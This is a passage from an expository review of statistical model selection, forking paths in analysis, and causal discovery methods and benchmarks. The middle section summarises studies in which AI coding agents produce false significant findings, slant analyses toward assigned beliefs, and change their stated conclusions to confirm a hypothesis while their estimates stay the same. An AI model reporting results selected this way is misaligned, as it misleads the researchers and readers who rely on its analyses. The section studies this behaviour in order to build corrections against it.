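5. Check the survivors for curved relations and interactions, then test every small subset of them against the model that contains all the survivors. Report every subset that the test does not reject.

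If 15 variables survive, the last step involves 575 subsets of up to three variables. Any two variables appear together on at most one line of the cube, so a gene that is only correlated with a true cause will often survive alongside it. Keeping both would be unnecessary for prediction, but here it shows readers that the data do not clearly favour one gene over the other. The researcher can also rearrange the variables in the cube at random and repeat the procedure. If different variables survive, the result is fragile.

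Because the method uses the data to choose the survivors, it can fall into Freedman's trap itself. Battey and Cox (2018) examined this in *Large numbers of explanatory variables* with 500 simulations, each with 100 cases and 1,000 variables. One variable had a real effect, and another had a correlation of 0.9 with it but no effect of its own. They used a 1% test for the final step, so the set should contain the true model 99% of the time.

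| Size of the real effect | Data for the two stages | True variable survives | True model in the final set | False models in the set, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | 100% | 57% | 6.8 |
| 1 | separate | 100% | 99% | 15.7 |
| 0.6 | same | 96% | 45% | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | separate | 74% | 74% | 13.1 |

Using the same data to select and test models inflates the fit of the selected models, which makes the true model look worse by comparison. Splitting the sample corrects the test when the effect is strong, but when it is weaker, the first part of the data is often too small to find the true variable. The sets of retained models also grow quickly when more variables are correlated with the true one. With three correlated variables instead of one, a split sample and an effect of 1, the set contained 68 false models on average.

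Lewis and Battey (2023), in *Cox reduction and confidence sets of models*, worked out which models end up in the set. They show that the true model is included with a probability that approaches the chosen level if three conditions hold. Every true variable must have survived the reduction, the final tests must be independent of it, and the true model must be no larger than the largest subset tested. Nobody can check the last condition. A false model tends to stay in if its variables can reproduce nearly all of the true signal, which one can measure by

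(number of cases × variance of the signal it cannot reproduce) / noise variance.

Their numerical example has 100 cases and 25 variables, few enough to skip the reduction. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 1. The correlation between any two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0.99, and every other correlation is 0.5. The lasso selected x₂ alone. Among the subsets of the first three variables, the test at the 1% level accepted four: x₂ alone, x₁ with x₂, x₂ with x₃, and all three. The fitted values from all four had correlations of at least 0.97 with those of the full model, so the choice among them hardly matters for prediction. But a biologist who saw only the lasso's result would not know that x₁ and x₃ might also matter, though of the two only x₁ does.

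The formula explains why the model with x₂ alone passed. The part of the signal that x₂ cannot reproduce has a variance of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, so the measure is 100 × 0.02 = 2. The test statistic for a correct one-variable model would average 24, and the test rejects above 43, so adding 2 to the average makes little difference. For x₄ alone the measure is 298, and the test will reject it every time. Chance still affects which models are in the set. The test rejected x₁ alone, although the simulation treats x₁ and x₂ exactly alike.

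The measure grows with the number of cases, so more data can resolve this ambiguity. Rejecting x₂ alone in four samples out of five would take about 1,500 cases instead of 100. Until then, Battey and Cox would have researchers use their knowledge of the subject to choose among the remaining models.

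## What changes when AI agents choose the analysis?

A p-value can be invalid even when the researcher runs only one test. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes an analyst who studies how a higher minimum wage affects employment and can look at either teenagers or adults. The analyst plots the data, sees a clearer change among teenagers, and tests only them. If the higher wage has no effect and the two groups vary independently, this procedure will produce a significant result at the 5% level in 9.75% of samples (1 − 0.95²), because the analyst would have tested the adults if their change had been clearer.

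Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths in 2013. Most analyses have many more forks, such as which outcome to use, whom to include and what to control for. Ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 specifications, and a competent analyst could defend many of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which 29 teams used the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, or slightly lower odds of a red card for players of colour, to 2.93, or nearly three times the odds.

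People used to try different specifications slowly, because each one took time to program. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) says that AI assistants have cut that time from hours to seconds, and that they leave no record of earlier attempts unless the user keeps one. The conversation also makes each attempt feel like a refinement of the last, although it is another draw from the possible results.

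Gunsilius and colleagues gave four current AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs.

### Opposing beliefs, same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether agents also follow their stated beliefs when nobody asks for a striking result. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affect teenagers' mental health, and how the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants them relaxed. They gave every persona the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

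Each agent, a copy of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could look back at all its earlier results before choosing the next ten. It then picked one of its 100 models as its finding. With 20 agents per persona, the experiment produced 160 reports.

For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys and whose views on immigration were known. Teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects on support for welfare. On average, the two camps differed by 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The gap between the agents was 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the human gap. But the agents disagreed far more than the human teams about the strength of the evidence. Their Z-statistics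 (estimates divided by standard errors) differed by 5.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relation to welfare attitudes. The personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, so analytical choices alone can produce disagreement. The gap on the real data was two and a half times as large, perhaps because different measures of immigration have real but different relations to welfare attitudes, which gave the agents more to choose from. Gaps also appeared with another agent, Codex, and when every agent had to estimate the same quantity.

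Reviewers passed most of the reports. One agent first corrected errors in the analyses' uncertainty calculations. A reviewing agent from a different company then read a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, and passed 137 of the 160 (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses, three people to each, and the majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40, about as often as two reviewers would if they passed 86% and 78% at random, so these results do not show that it objects to the same analyses as people do. Still, it passed both personas' reports at similar rates, and the gaps above include only reports that it passed.

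### Exploration and selection

Because the agents recorded every model, Miao and colleagues could see where the beliefs had an effect. They averaged the estimates in each round and compared the two personas. The gap was near zero in the first round and had widened by the tenth. They attribute this to exploration, meaning that the agents had tried different kinds of models. The gap was wider still in the models the agents finally reported than in the tenth-round average, which they attribute to selection. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

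The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration works. Models that used the flow of new migrants had about five times the odds of a positive result, and those that used the stock of foreign-born residents had about a ninth. Agents with the pro-immigration persona used flows more often and stocks less often than agents with the anti-immigration persona.

In another case, two agents with opposing personas found nearly the same negative effect in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence. The other pointed out that the countries might differ in other ways, and planned to compare each country with itself over time. That concern was reasonable, but only the agent whose persona conflicted with the result raised it.

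Publishing all 100 models would let readers see which results the agent passed over, but it would not correct biased exploration, because the models would still come from the part of the range of possible analyses that the agent tended to explore.

### The m-value and its reference set

Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a finding with the results of many other acceptable analyses of the same data. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, the m-value of a reported result t is

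m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

An m-value compares a result with what other analyses would give on the same sample, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis would give on other samples.

They estimate it with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of the two opposing personas and 20 with a neutral one. Of about 6,000 recorded models, the 4,392 that passed review became the reference set. The procedure cost about $100. Most of the estimates (71%) were negative, but the middle 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could defend either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

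Miao and colleagues then placed 897 models from the human teams in this distribution. One had a Z-statistic of −12.2. About 1.5% of the agents' models were at least that negative, so its m-value was 0.03. If the human models were random draws from the same distribution, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

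This reading assumes that people and agents would otherwise choose from the same possible analyses in the same proportions. But about 20% of the human models belonged to families of models that the agents never used. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents the same research question. Claude Code's main specification put stocks and flows into one regression, which none of the 342 human models they sampled did.

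The instructions also shaped the reference set, because Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents more freedom in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. About a third of the resulting decisions did not fit any of the 21 categories used to sort them, according to Balaji and colleagues. Rebuilding the reference set with Codex changed few of the m-values, but this tested only the effect of using a different agent.

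Understated standard errors could also explain the extreme human results. Everyone surveyed in one country in one year has the same immigration figure, so treating these people as independent will inflate the Z-statistic. Only the agents' models had to pass a review for serious errors of this sort.

Even with an ideal reference set, an unusual result may be correct. Suppose 98 of 100 analysts studying process C, where health affects both exercise and mood, leave out health and estimate the effect of exercise at 0.6, while the other two include it and get the true effect of −0.3. The two correct analyses have an m-value of 0.04.

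### When the verdict moves and the estimates do not

Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three prompts. All three asked the agent to use the same international surveys to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. One prompt was neutral. Another told the agent that it believed the hypothesis and supported tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

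The stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their results. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, and the verdicts changed no more than chance would explain. The instruction to confirm the hypothesis had a very different effect on Claude Code:

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly below zero | Runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
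| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to confirm | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to confirm | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code needed almost no new estimates to change its conclusion. A neutral run produced 53 estimates on average, and roughly ten were significantly negative, so an agent looking for evidence of a negative effect could already find it among them.

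Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as four of six effects being negative and significant. None of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. Under the confirmatory prompt, only eight plans included a rule. But based on the published counts, at least six of those eight runs must have supported the hypothesis, so missing rules cannot be the whole explanation. After seeing its results, one run adopted a new rule that counted how many of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction.

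The two studies seem to disagree about whether a belief alone biases an agent, but they used different prompts and comparisons. Miao and colleagues used personas to tell the agent to approach the analysis from its own perspective, and reminded it of that perspective in every round. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once. They also compared one belief with a neutral prompt, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap.

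The studies also measured different outcomes. Miao and colleagues looked at the single model each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which hides any selection among them. Averaging doesn't explain why exploration was biased in one study but not detectably biased in the other, though the reminders, the ten compulsory rounds or the different language models might.

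Miao and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a belief can steer an agent's headline result when the agent is repeatedly reminded of it, has to search widely and must report one number. In the other study, an agent's written conclusion changed almost completely while its estimates stayed nearly the same, so checking the estimates is not enough. That result comes from one agent and one question, and Codex mostly did not comply.

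### One story for many mechanisms

Forking paths are analysis choices that lead to different estimates, but an agent can also mislead when every choice leads to the same estimate, because several mechanisms may explain it. McCormick uses the term "narrative collapse" for presenting one explanation as settled when the evidence is compatible with several conflicting ones.

Suppose an agent analyses the exercise and mood data and writes that exercise improves mood. Every regression of mood on exercise gives about 0.6, so this finding would have an unremarkable m-value. But processes A, B and C all fit the data, and depending on which one generated the data, getting people to exercise more would improve their mood, leave it unchanged or lower it.

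Listing more causes doesn't necessarily help. An agent could write that exercise, mood and general health all influence one another, which sounds cautious but hides the disagreement about what an exercise programme would do. In McCormick's view, a good answer identifies the incompatible mechanisms, the assumptions behind each, the conclusions they share and the evidence that would distinguish them.

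People also settle on one story too early, a problem known as narrative collapse. McCormick argues that language models make this fast and easy, and that conversation can make it worse, because an agent that has committed to a mechanism may defend and elaborate it when the user asks follow-up questions. He says how often this happens is an open empirical question. Some critics call narrative collapse an interface design problem. McCormick partly agrees, and wants systems to attach a "mechanism card" to each explanation, listing its assumptions and at least one test that could refute it.

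Ashton adds that polished output can hide a faulty measurement. In one of her examples, an education agency asks an AI assistant whether a reading programme raised test scores. The assistant reports a significant improvement with all the usual diagnostics, but the state had introduced a new reading test in the same year, so the analysis measured the change of test instead of the programme's effect.

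### Recording and replaying the agent

The simplest safeguard is to record every model an agent fits, which is easier with agents than with people. The record has to include the code. When Balaji and colleagues compared scripts with written reports, they could recover only about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' decisions from the reports. Even a complete record of one run leaves out any other runs that the user discarded.

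Someone also has to read the record. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people analyses by an AI agent. Participants who saw a single, deliberately extreme result rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own. Those who saw several paths relied less on the extreme result and came closer to the median. These benefits mostly shrank when the display had nine paths instead of three, so showing people thousands is unlikely to help.

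Gunsilius and colleagues make use of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again without remembering what it found. They rerun it with the same prompt on random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also run the chosen analysis on each subsample to see where it gives a favourable result. The correction is

λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result is favourable) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall),

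and the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. In the minimum-wage example, the analyst chooses teenagers half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when their result is significant at 5%. So λ is 1.95, and a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, the true error rate.

On the immigration data, an agent running GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It requires replaying the agent many times, and the agent's choices must be reasonably stable. The user must also have written the prompt without reference to the data. Rephrasing the request after reading the result is another selection, which replaying the agent does not measure.

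### Committing to an analysis in advance

Researchers can prevent selection by preregistering, or publicly committing to an analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration protects much less when the data already exist, because an agent can try a hundred models in 15 minutes before anyone registers a plan. Ashton proposes an "Analysis Contract", in which analysts check that the data suit the method, audit where the data came from, and state beforehand what result would count against their claim. She considers this necessary but not sufficient, because an analyst can ask the AI whether the data meet the method's assumptions and the AI can confidently answer that they do.

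Some studies use a language model to produce their data, for example by having it judge which of two food diaries contains fewer calories. A researcher can then reword the prompt until the answers show the desired effect. To reduce this risk, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the prompt, the settings and the analysis, then run everything on the first eligible model released afterwards. This works because researchers cannot tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. In the paper's data, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

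One study tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect. In one task, the model had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, it had to say which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should be chosen half the time. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the part of the study that the researchers had preregistered themselves, it did not recur in six of seven cases.

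These rates are less impressive given how low the threshold for a false effect was. In the diary task, the threshold was 53% of 100 pairs, which a model answering by coin toss would reach on 31% of attempts. False effects occurred in 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and settings, or 24%, and recurred in 27% of cases. A combination that had already produced a false effect was therefore hardly more likely than any other to do so again. This supports the idea that committing in advance removes most of the advantage of searching, but a study would still need a stricter threshold to keep false findings rare.

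The protocol also works only when the language model's answers are the data. A new model that runs the registered regression on an old survey will get the same coefficient as the previous model. For comparable protection with survey data, researchers would have to register the code before the next round of the survey.

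## Which data and tests make a discovery reliable?

Testing a specification on a new round of a survey, like splitting the sample, guards against one that fitted the earlier data by luck. But a new round can't distinguish process A from process B in the exercise-and-mood example, because both imply the same data in every round. Choosing between them requires data for which they make different predictions, which usually come from an experiment or from places and times where conditions differ.

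### One intervention on three candidate graphs

PC could use observations of rain, soil moisture and wheat yield to find which variables are connected, but not the directions of the arrows, so three graphs remained possible. Suppose a researcher now irrigates a random half of the fields, which sets their moisture from outside the system.

| Graph | Does rainfall change? | Does yield change? |
|---|---|---|
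| rain → moisture → yield | no | yes |
| rain ← moisture → yield | yes | yes |
| rain ← moisture ← yield | yes | no |

If yield changes and rainfall doesn't, only the first graph fits the result. We already knew that irrigation doesn't cause rain, but the same reasoning works for three genes when we don't know which affects which.

The variable a researcher chooses to change affects how many graphs the experiment can rule out. Seeding clouds to change the rain would alter moisture and yield under the first graph but neither under the other two, so if the first graph were wrong, two candidates would remain. In a chain of 50 variables, which belongs to a class of 50 graphs, the best place to start is the middle. The researcher changes the 25th variable and checks whether the 24th and 26th respond, which leaves at most 25 graphs. Repeating this in the middle of the remaining stretch always finds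 the right graph within five interventions in total.

An intervention can also reveal an effect that was hidden because another effect cancelled it out. In the drug example, dose and symptoms were uncorrelated because doctors gave higher doses to sicker patients. If a researcher assigns doses at random, dose no longer depends on severity, and each extra unit lowers average symptoms by one.

All of this assumes that the intervention directly changes only its target, and that the sample is large enough to show the response. Irrigation that washes fertiliser out of the soil would violate the first assumption, because the loss of fertiliser also affects the yield.

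### Mendel's crosses and the foul-air theory

McCormick attributes Mendel's success to the design of his study. Mendel chose discrete traits, controlled which plants mated, and tested a narrow hypothesis.

Many naturalists of Mendel's time believed that offspring blend their parents' traits. A trait like human height could hardly have refuted them, since a child of middling height fits both blending and separate hereditary factors. Mendel instead tested 34 varieties of pea for two years to find lines that bred true, and picked traits with clear classes, such as round or wrinkled seeds. When he crossed round with wrinkled, all the hybrid seeds were round, which blending does not predict. It also does not predict the wrinkled seeds among the hybrids' own offspring, which made up 1,850 of 7,324.

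The coin-toss model, which gives every seed a ¾ chance of being round, still fits these counts. Mendel ruled it out by growing plants from the round seeds, letting them fertilise themselves as peas normally do, and looking at each plant's seeds. On his theory, a third of these plants carry only the factor for roundness, so all their seeds should be round. Under the coin-toss model, a plant with 30 seeds has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of producing only round ones. For the 565 plants Mendel raised, his theory predicts about 188 with only round seeds, while the coin-toss model predicts practically none. He counted 193, and his theory had no constant that he could have adjusted to get this number.

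The biology of Mendel's peas also helped him, because each trait he studied depended on a single factor. When he later crossed hawkweeds, the ratios did not appear. Botanists eventually found that hawkweeds produce most of their seeds without fertilisation.

The foul-air, or miasma, theory predicted disease well but never passed a test of this kind. Clearing away filth often improved health, but it removed the smells and the germs together, so the improvement did not show which of them caused disease. The theory did harm when an intervention separated the smells from the germs. In the late 1840s, London's sewer authorities flushed foul-smelling waste from the city's drains into the Thames, which supplied many Londoners with drinking water.

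The physician John Snow found a better comparison in 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets in south London, so their customers breathed the same air. The first company drew its water from a polluted stretch of the Thames and the second from further upstream. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second.

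### Invariant causal prediction

Snow used a difference between water supplies that nobody had created for research. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents an algorithm that systematically uses such differences. It needs data on the same variables from several environments, such as towns, years or experimental conditions. The outcome keeps the same relation to its full set of direct causes in every environment, provided nothing interferes with the mechanism that produces the outcome. The algorithm therefore looks for sets of predictors whose relation to the outcome stays the same.

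1. List every possible set of predictors, including the empty one.
2. For each set, regress the outcome on those predictors and test whether the coefficients and the leftover variance are the same in every environment. Reject the set if they are not.
3. Report only the predictors that appear in every set the test did not reject.

Suppose exercise affects mood as in process A, and mood affects how much people laugh, with laughter = mood + noise of variance 1. In town 1, exercise has variance 1. In town 2 some people train hard and others hardly move, so exercise has variance 4. With unlimited data, the regressions give:

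| Predictors of mood | Town 1 | Town 2 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 1 | variance 2.08 | no |
| Exercise | slope 0.60, leftover variance 0.64 | slope 0.60, leftover variance 0.64 | yes |
| Laughter | slope 0.50, leftover variance 0.50 | slope 0.68, leftover variance 0.68 | no |
| Exercise and laughter | slopes 0.37 and 0.39, leftover variance 0.39 | slopes 0.37 and 0.39, leftover variance 0.39 | yes |

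Two sets remain, and exercise is the only variable in both, so the algorithm correctly identifies exercise as a cause of mood. It does not identify laughter as a cause, although laughter improves the predictions.

With tests at the 5% level, the algorithm provably reports a false cause in at most 5% of samples. The true set of direct causes passes its own test at least 95% of the time. When it passes, it is one of the surviving sets, so any predictor common to all of them must be a true cause. The algorithm therefore needs no correction for the number of sets tested, though 20 predictors already give about a million. It also doesn't assume faithfulness, and the user need not know which variables changed between environments.

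The user must assume that the mechanism that produces the outcome is the same in every environment, and that the regression has the right form, which is linear in the main version. The method can also be invalid if the outcome and its predictors share hidden causes, though Peters and colleagues describe some exceptions.

Because of this caution, the algorithm often returns no predictors. With only one environment, the empty set always passes, so no predictor belongs to every set that passes. The same happens if the towns differ only in how readily people laugh, because mood then has the same variance in both. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that in practice the result is often empty or includes very few of the true causes. More varied environments can only add to the causes that the method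 can identify.

Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments in which biologists switched off single genes in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in untreated yeast, so the empty set of causes failed the test. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they could no longer detect a difference. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity, and the algorithm will report it unless some set without it also passes.

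### Causal predictors in new domains

Predictors that keep the same relation to the outcome should be useful for forecasting in new places, but adding other predictors may improve the forecasts. In both towns, predicting mood from exercise alone leaves an error of 0.64, and adding laughter, an effect of mood, cuts it to 0.39. Suppose the model with both predictors is then used in a third town, where laughter is a noisier sign of mood. It still predicts better than exercise alone unless the variance of the noise in laughter is more than about 2.6 times as large as before.

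Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set was naturally divided into domains, so they could train models in some and test them in another. For every task, they used published research and expert advice to sort the variables by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they counted four of 25 variables as clearly causal, including education and past smoking. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" variables also included some, such as obesity, that may be both causes and effects of diabetes. They classed another six, such as high blood pressure, as effects.

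In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also fell no more in the new domain than that of causal models, except for hospital mortality, where the causal model's accuracy fell less because it predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone. In the five tasks with variables that were clearly effects of the outcome, adding these to the causal variables improved predictions in the new domain. Machine learning methods designed to find stable relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables.

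Discovery algorithms did not help either. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply it, and PC did so in four of 14. PC classified the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt consider the number of weeks worked an effect.

The causal models did worse partly because they had so little information. They used five of 7,491 variables in the intensive-care data, and in seven of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the most common outcome. But models using the larger groups of arguably causal variables did not beat those using all the variables either. Nastl and Hardt do not think their results contradict the theory, which says that causal models have the lowest worst-case error when the predictors may change by any amount. They doubt that such conditions are common in data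 like these.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the variables labelled causal often weren't stable. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps. In the income data, for example, place of birth and race were labelled causal, but their relation to income changed a lot between domains, while the relations of many non-causal variables hardly changed. The researchers suspect wrong labels or hidden common causes. In a simulation, the model with only causal variables did better than the model with all variables when they reversed the effect of the non-causal variables between training and testing, but did worse without the reversal.

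The reply explains the result, but the result's practical lesson still holds because an analyst who picks causes from the literature can make the same mistakes. The simulation shows that a reversal would favour causal models, but not how often reversals happen. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue that a data set can test the value of causal variables only if the other correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain.

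Nastl and Hardt mention one such case, predicting deaths from pneumonia. In hospital records, patients with asthma died less often because doctors gave them intensive care. A hospital relying on a model that learned this pattern would wrongly send asthmatics home.

A few cases from the new domain can help an analyst choose between a causal model and its competitors. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the difference between the models' errors, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. In the third town, the causal model's advantage is about 0.21 if the noise in laughter has variance 4, and 0.024 if it has variance 2.8. By this rule, an analyst needs roughly eight times as many people to recognise the better model when the variance is 2.8. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when conditions change a lot.

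### Machines with known wiring

CauFin's scores and Nastl and Hardt's choice of variables both depended on expert labels. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, avoided this by building two computer-controlled devices whose physics they understood. One is the wind tunnel on which PCMCI+ did about as well as guessing. Its fans push air past pressure sensors. The other is a light tunnel, in which a lamp shines through two rotating polarisers, filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them. A computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41 numerical ones. The true graph has an arrow from X to Y if changing X alters later measurements of Y, which the team checked with randomised experiments. A missing arrow is less certain, because an effect may have been too weak to detect.

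One discovery algorithm, GES, was run on observations from the light tunnel, and another, UT-IGSP, on data that included interventions. Both found the strong, nearly linear effects of the lamp's colour settings on the light sensors and the electric current, but had trouble with the polarisers, whose effect is far from linear, and with some small extra lights that are noticeable only when the tunnel is dark. So the interventions did not make up for the algorithm's assumption that effects are linear. The poor result of PCMCI+ on the wind tunnel is harder to explain, because the data matched the setting for which its developers had designed it.

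The light tunnel gave a clearer result on prediction. The team changed various settings and tested how well regressions predicted a light sensor's reading. The regression on the three colour settings, the sensor's true causes, had the most stable error. Regressions with additional variables were more accurate under the original conditions, but did worse when an intervention affected one of those variables. Nastl and Hardt looked for this pattern and did not find it. In the light tunnel, the causes were known, and some of the changes were deliberate interventions on the additional variables.

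Gamella and colleagues offer the tunnels as a basic check that an algorithm should pass before it is used on a more complex system. They don't claim that an algorithm that passes will work there too.

### Designed interventions on genes

*A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalBench, which tests discovery on a much larger system. It uses CRISPR experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time and measured more than 200,000 cells after an intervention. An algorithm has to propose a network whose arrows show which genes regulate which others. Since nobody knows the full network, the benchmark checks a proposed arrow from gene A to gene B by comparing B's activity in cells where A was turned down with B's activity in untreated cells.

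On simulated data, methods that use interventions usually beat methods that only use observations, but they did not on these real cells. Chevalley and colleagues found that many algorithms' results were limited because the algorithms could not handle so many genes. An open competition based on the benchmark later produced better methods. The check can confirm that A affects B, but not that it does so directly, because turning down A may change B through a third gene.

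The problem may lie in the algorithms rather than the experiments. Turning down a gene and measuring the others shows what that gene affects in that type of cell, without any discovery algorithm. Inferring a whole network is harder because it requires combining thousands of such comparisons, each based on noisy measurements from a limited number of cells.

### Choosing the experiment that separates rival models

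In CausalBench, the algorithms receive data from experiments that biologists had already chosen. A scientist can instead choose the next experiment to distinguish between the explanations that earlier results haven't ruled out, as statisticians have recommended since the 1950s.

Consider an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. By the textbook law, the reaction rate levels off as the concentration C of the starting substance increases. By a rival law, too much of the substance blocks the enzyme. With suitable units and known constants, the two laws might be:

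| Concentration C | Textbook law: C/(1 + C) | Rival law: C/(1 + C + C²/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0909 | 0.0908 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.476 |

If each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, one measurement at C = 10 separates the laws by almost nine standard errors. A chemist would need about 27 million measurements at C = 0.1 to distinguish the laws equally well.

The usual measure of an experiment's value is its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about which model is right before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it. When two laws are equally plausible, the uncertainty is one bit. Measuring at C = 10 removes nearly all of it, while measuring once at C = 0.1 removes almost none.

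NewtonBench tests whether AI agents can choose experiments well. Tianshi Zheng and colleagues built its 324 tasks from altered physical laws, so that an agent can't just recite a textbook. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes 27 tasks in each of 12 areas of physics, one for each combination of three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system. The agent chooses input values, sees the results and must then submit the law it has inferred.

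*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks experiments on which its hypotheses disagree. A small language model proposes many candidate laws, and a larger one condenses them into a main hypothesis, some alternatives and a region worth testing. The system runs the experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, then refits the candidates with PySR and similar tools. It also refits them on resampled data to see whether the preferred law is stable. If it is, the system uses further experiments to refine that law.

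On NewtonBench they compared this system with PySR on a fixed data set and with four other methods that choose their experiments:

| Method | Chooses experiments | Correct law | Numerically accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | no | 24% | 75% |
| Bayesian optimisation | yes | 25% | 69% |
| Bayesian experimental design | yes | 11% | 64% |
| Language model alone | yes | 6% | 7% |
| Language model that can run code | yes | 7% | 10% |
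| LLM-AutoSciLab | yes | 68% | 82% |

PySR often found an accurate formula that was not the law, as in LSR-Synth. Bayesian optimisation recovered only slightly more laws than PySR with fixed data, and Bayesian experimental design recovered fewer, so choosing experiments was not enough by itself. LLM-AutoSciLab also generates its hypotheses differently, so the table doesn't isolate the value of its experiments. But when Kabra and colleagues removed the rule for choosing experiments by disagreement, performance dropped substantially on all three of their benchmarks.

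LLM-AutoSciLab exactly recovered 14 of the 45 simulated gene networks in the second benchmark. GIES, the best method that worked from fixed data, recovered three. Choosing interventions at random recovered one, and choosing those with the most uncertain outcome recovered two.

The third benchmark, on enzyme reactions, gives weaker evidence. LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 35% of the laws and Bayesian experimental design 32%, but these percentages seem to come from different sets of tasks. The published figures imply that LLM-AutoSciLab solved 20 of 57 tasks, including nine of 21 hard ones, and that Bayesian experimental design solved 12 of 38, a set with only three hard tasks. On the nine easy tasks, Bayesian experimental design solved seven and LLM-AutoSciLab solved five.

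Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, which was two years old, so a stronger language model might do better both alone and within the system. The experiments were also easier than real ones because they took place in simulators, and those for recovering equations had no measurement noise, so they didn't test the noise limit on finding formulas.

*Model Discovery Agent* describes a system that relies more on probability theory. It keeps a list of candidate models, weights them with Bayes' rule, and chooses the experiment with approximately the highest expected information gain. It prompts a language model for new candidates only when the best current one predicts poorly. In one enzyme task, the error fell sharply after the fifteenth measurement, when the language model proposed a law that none of the earlier candidates had matched.

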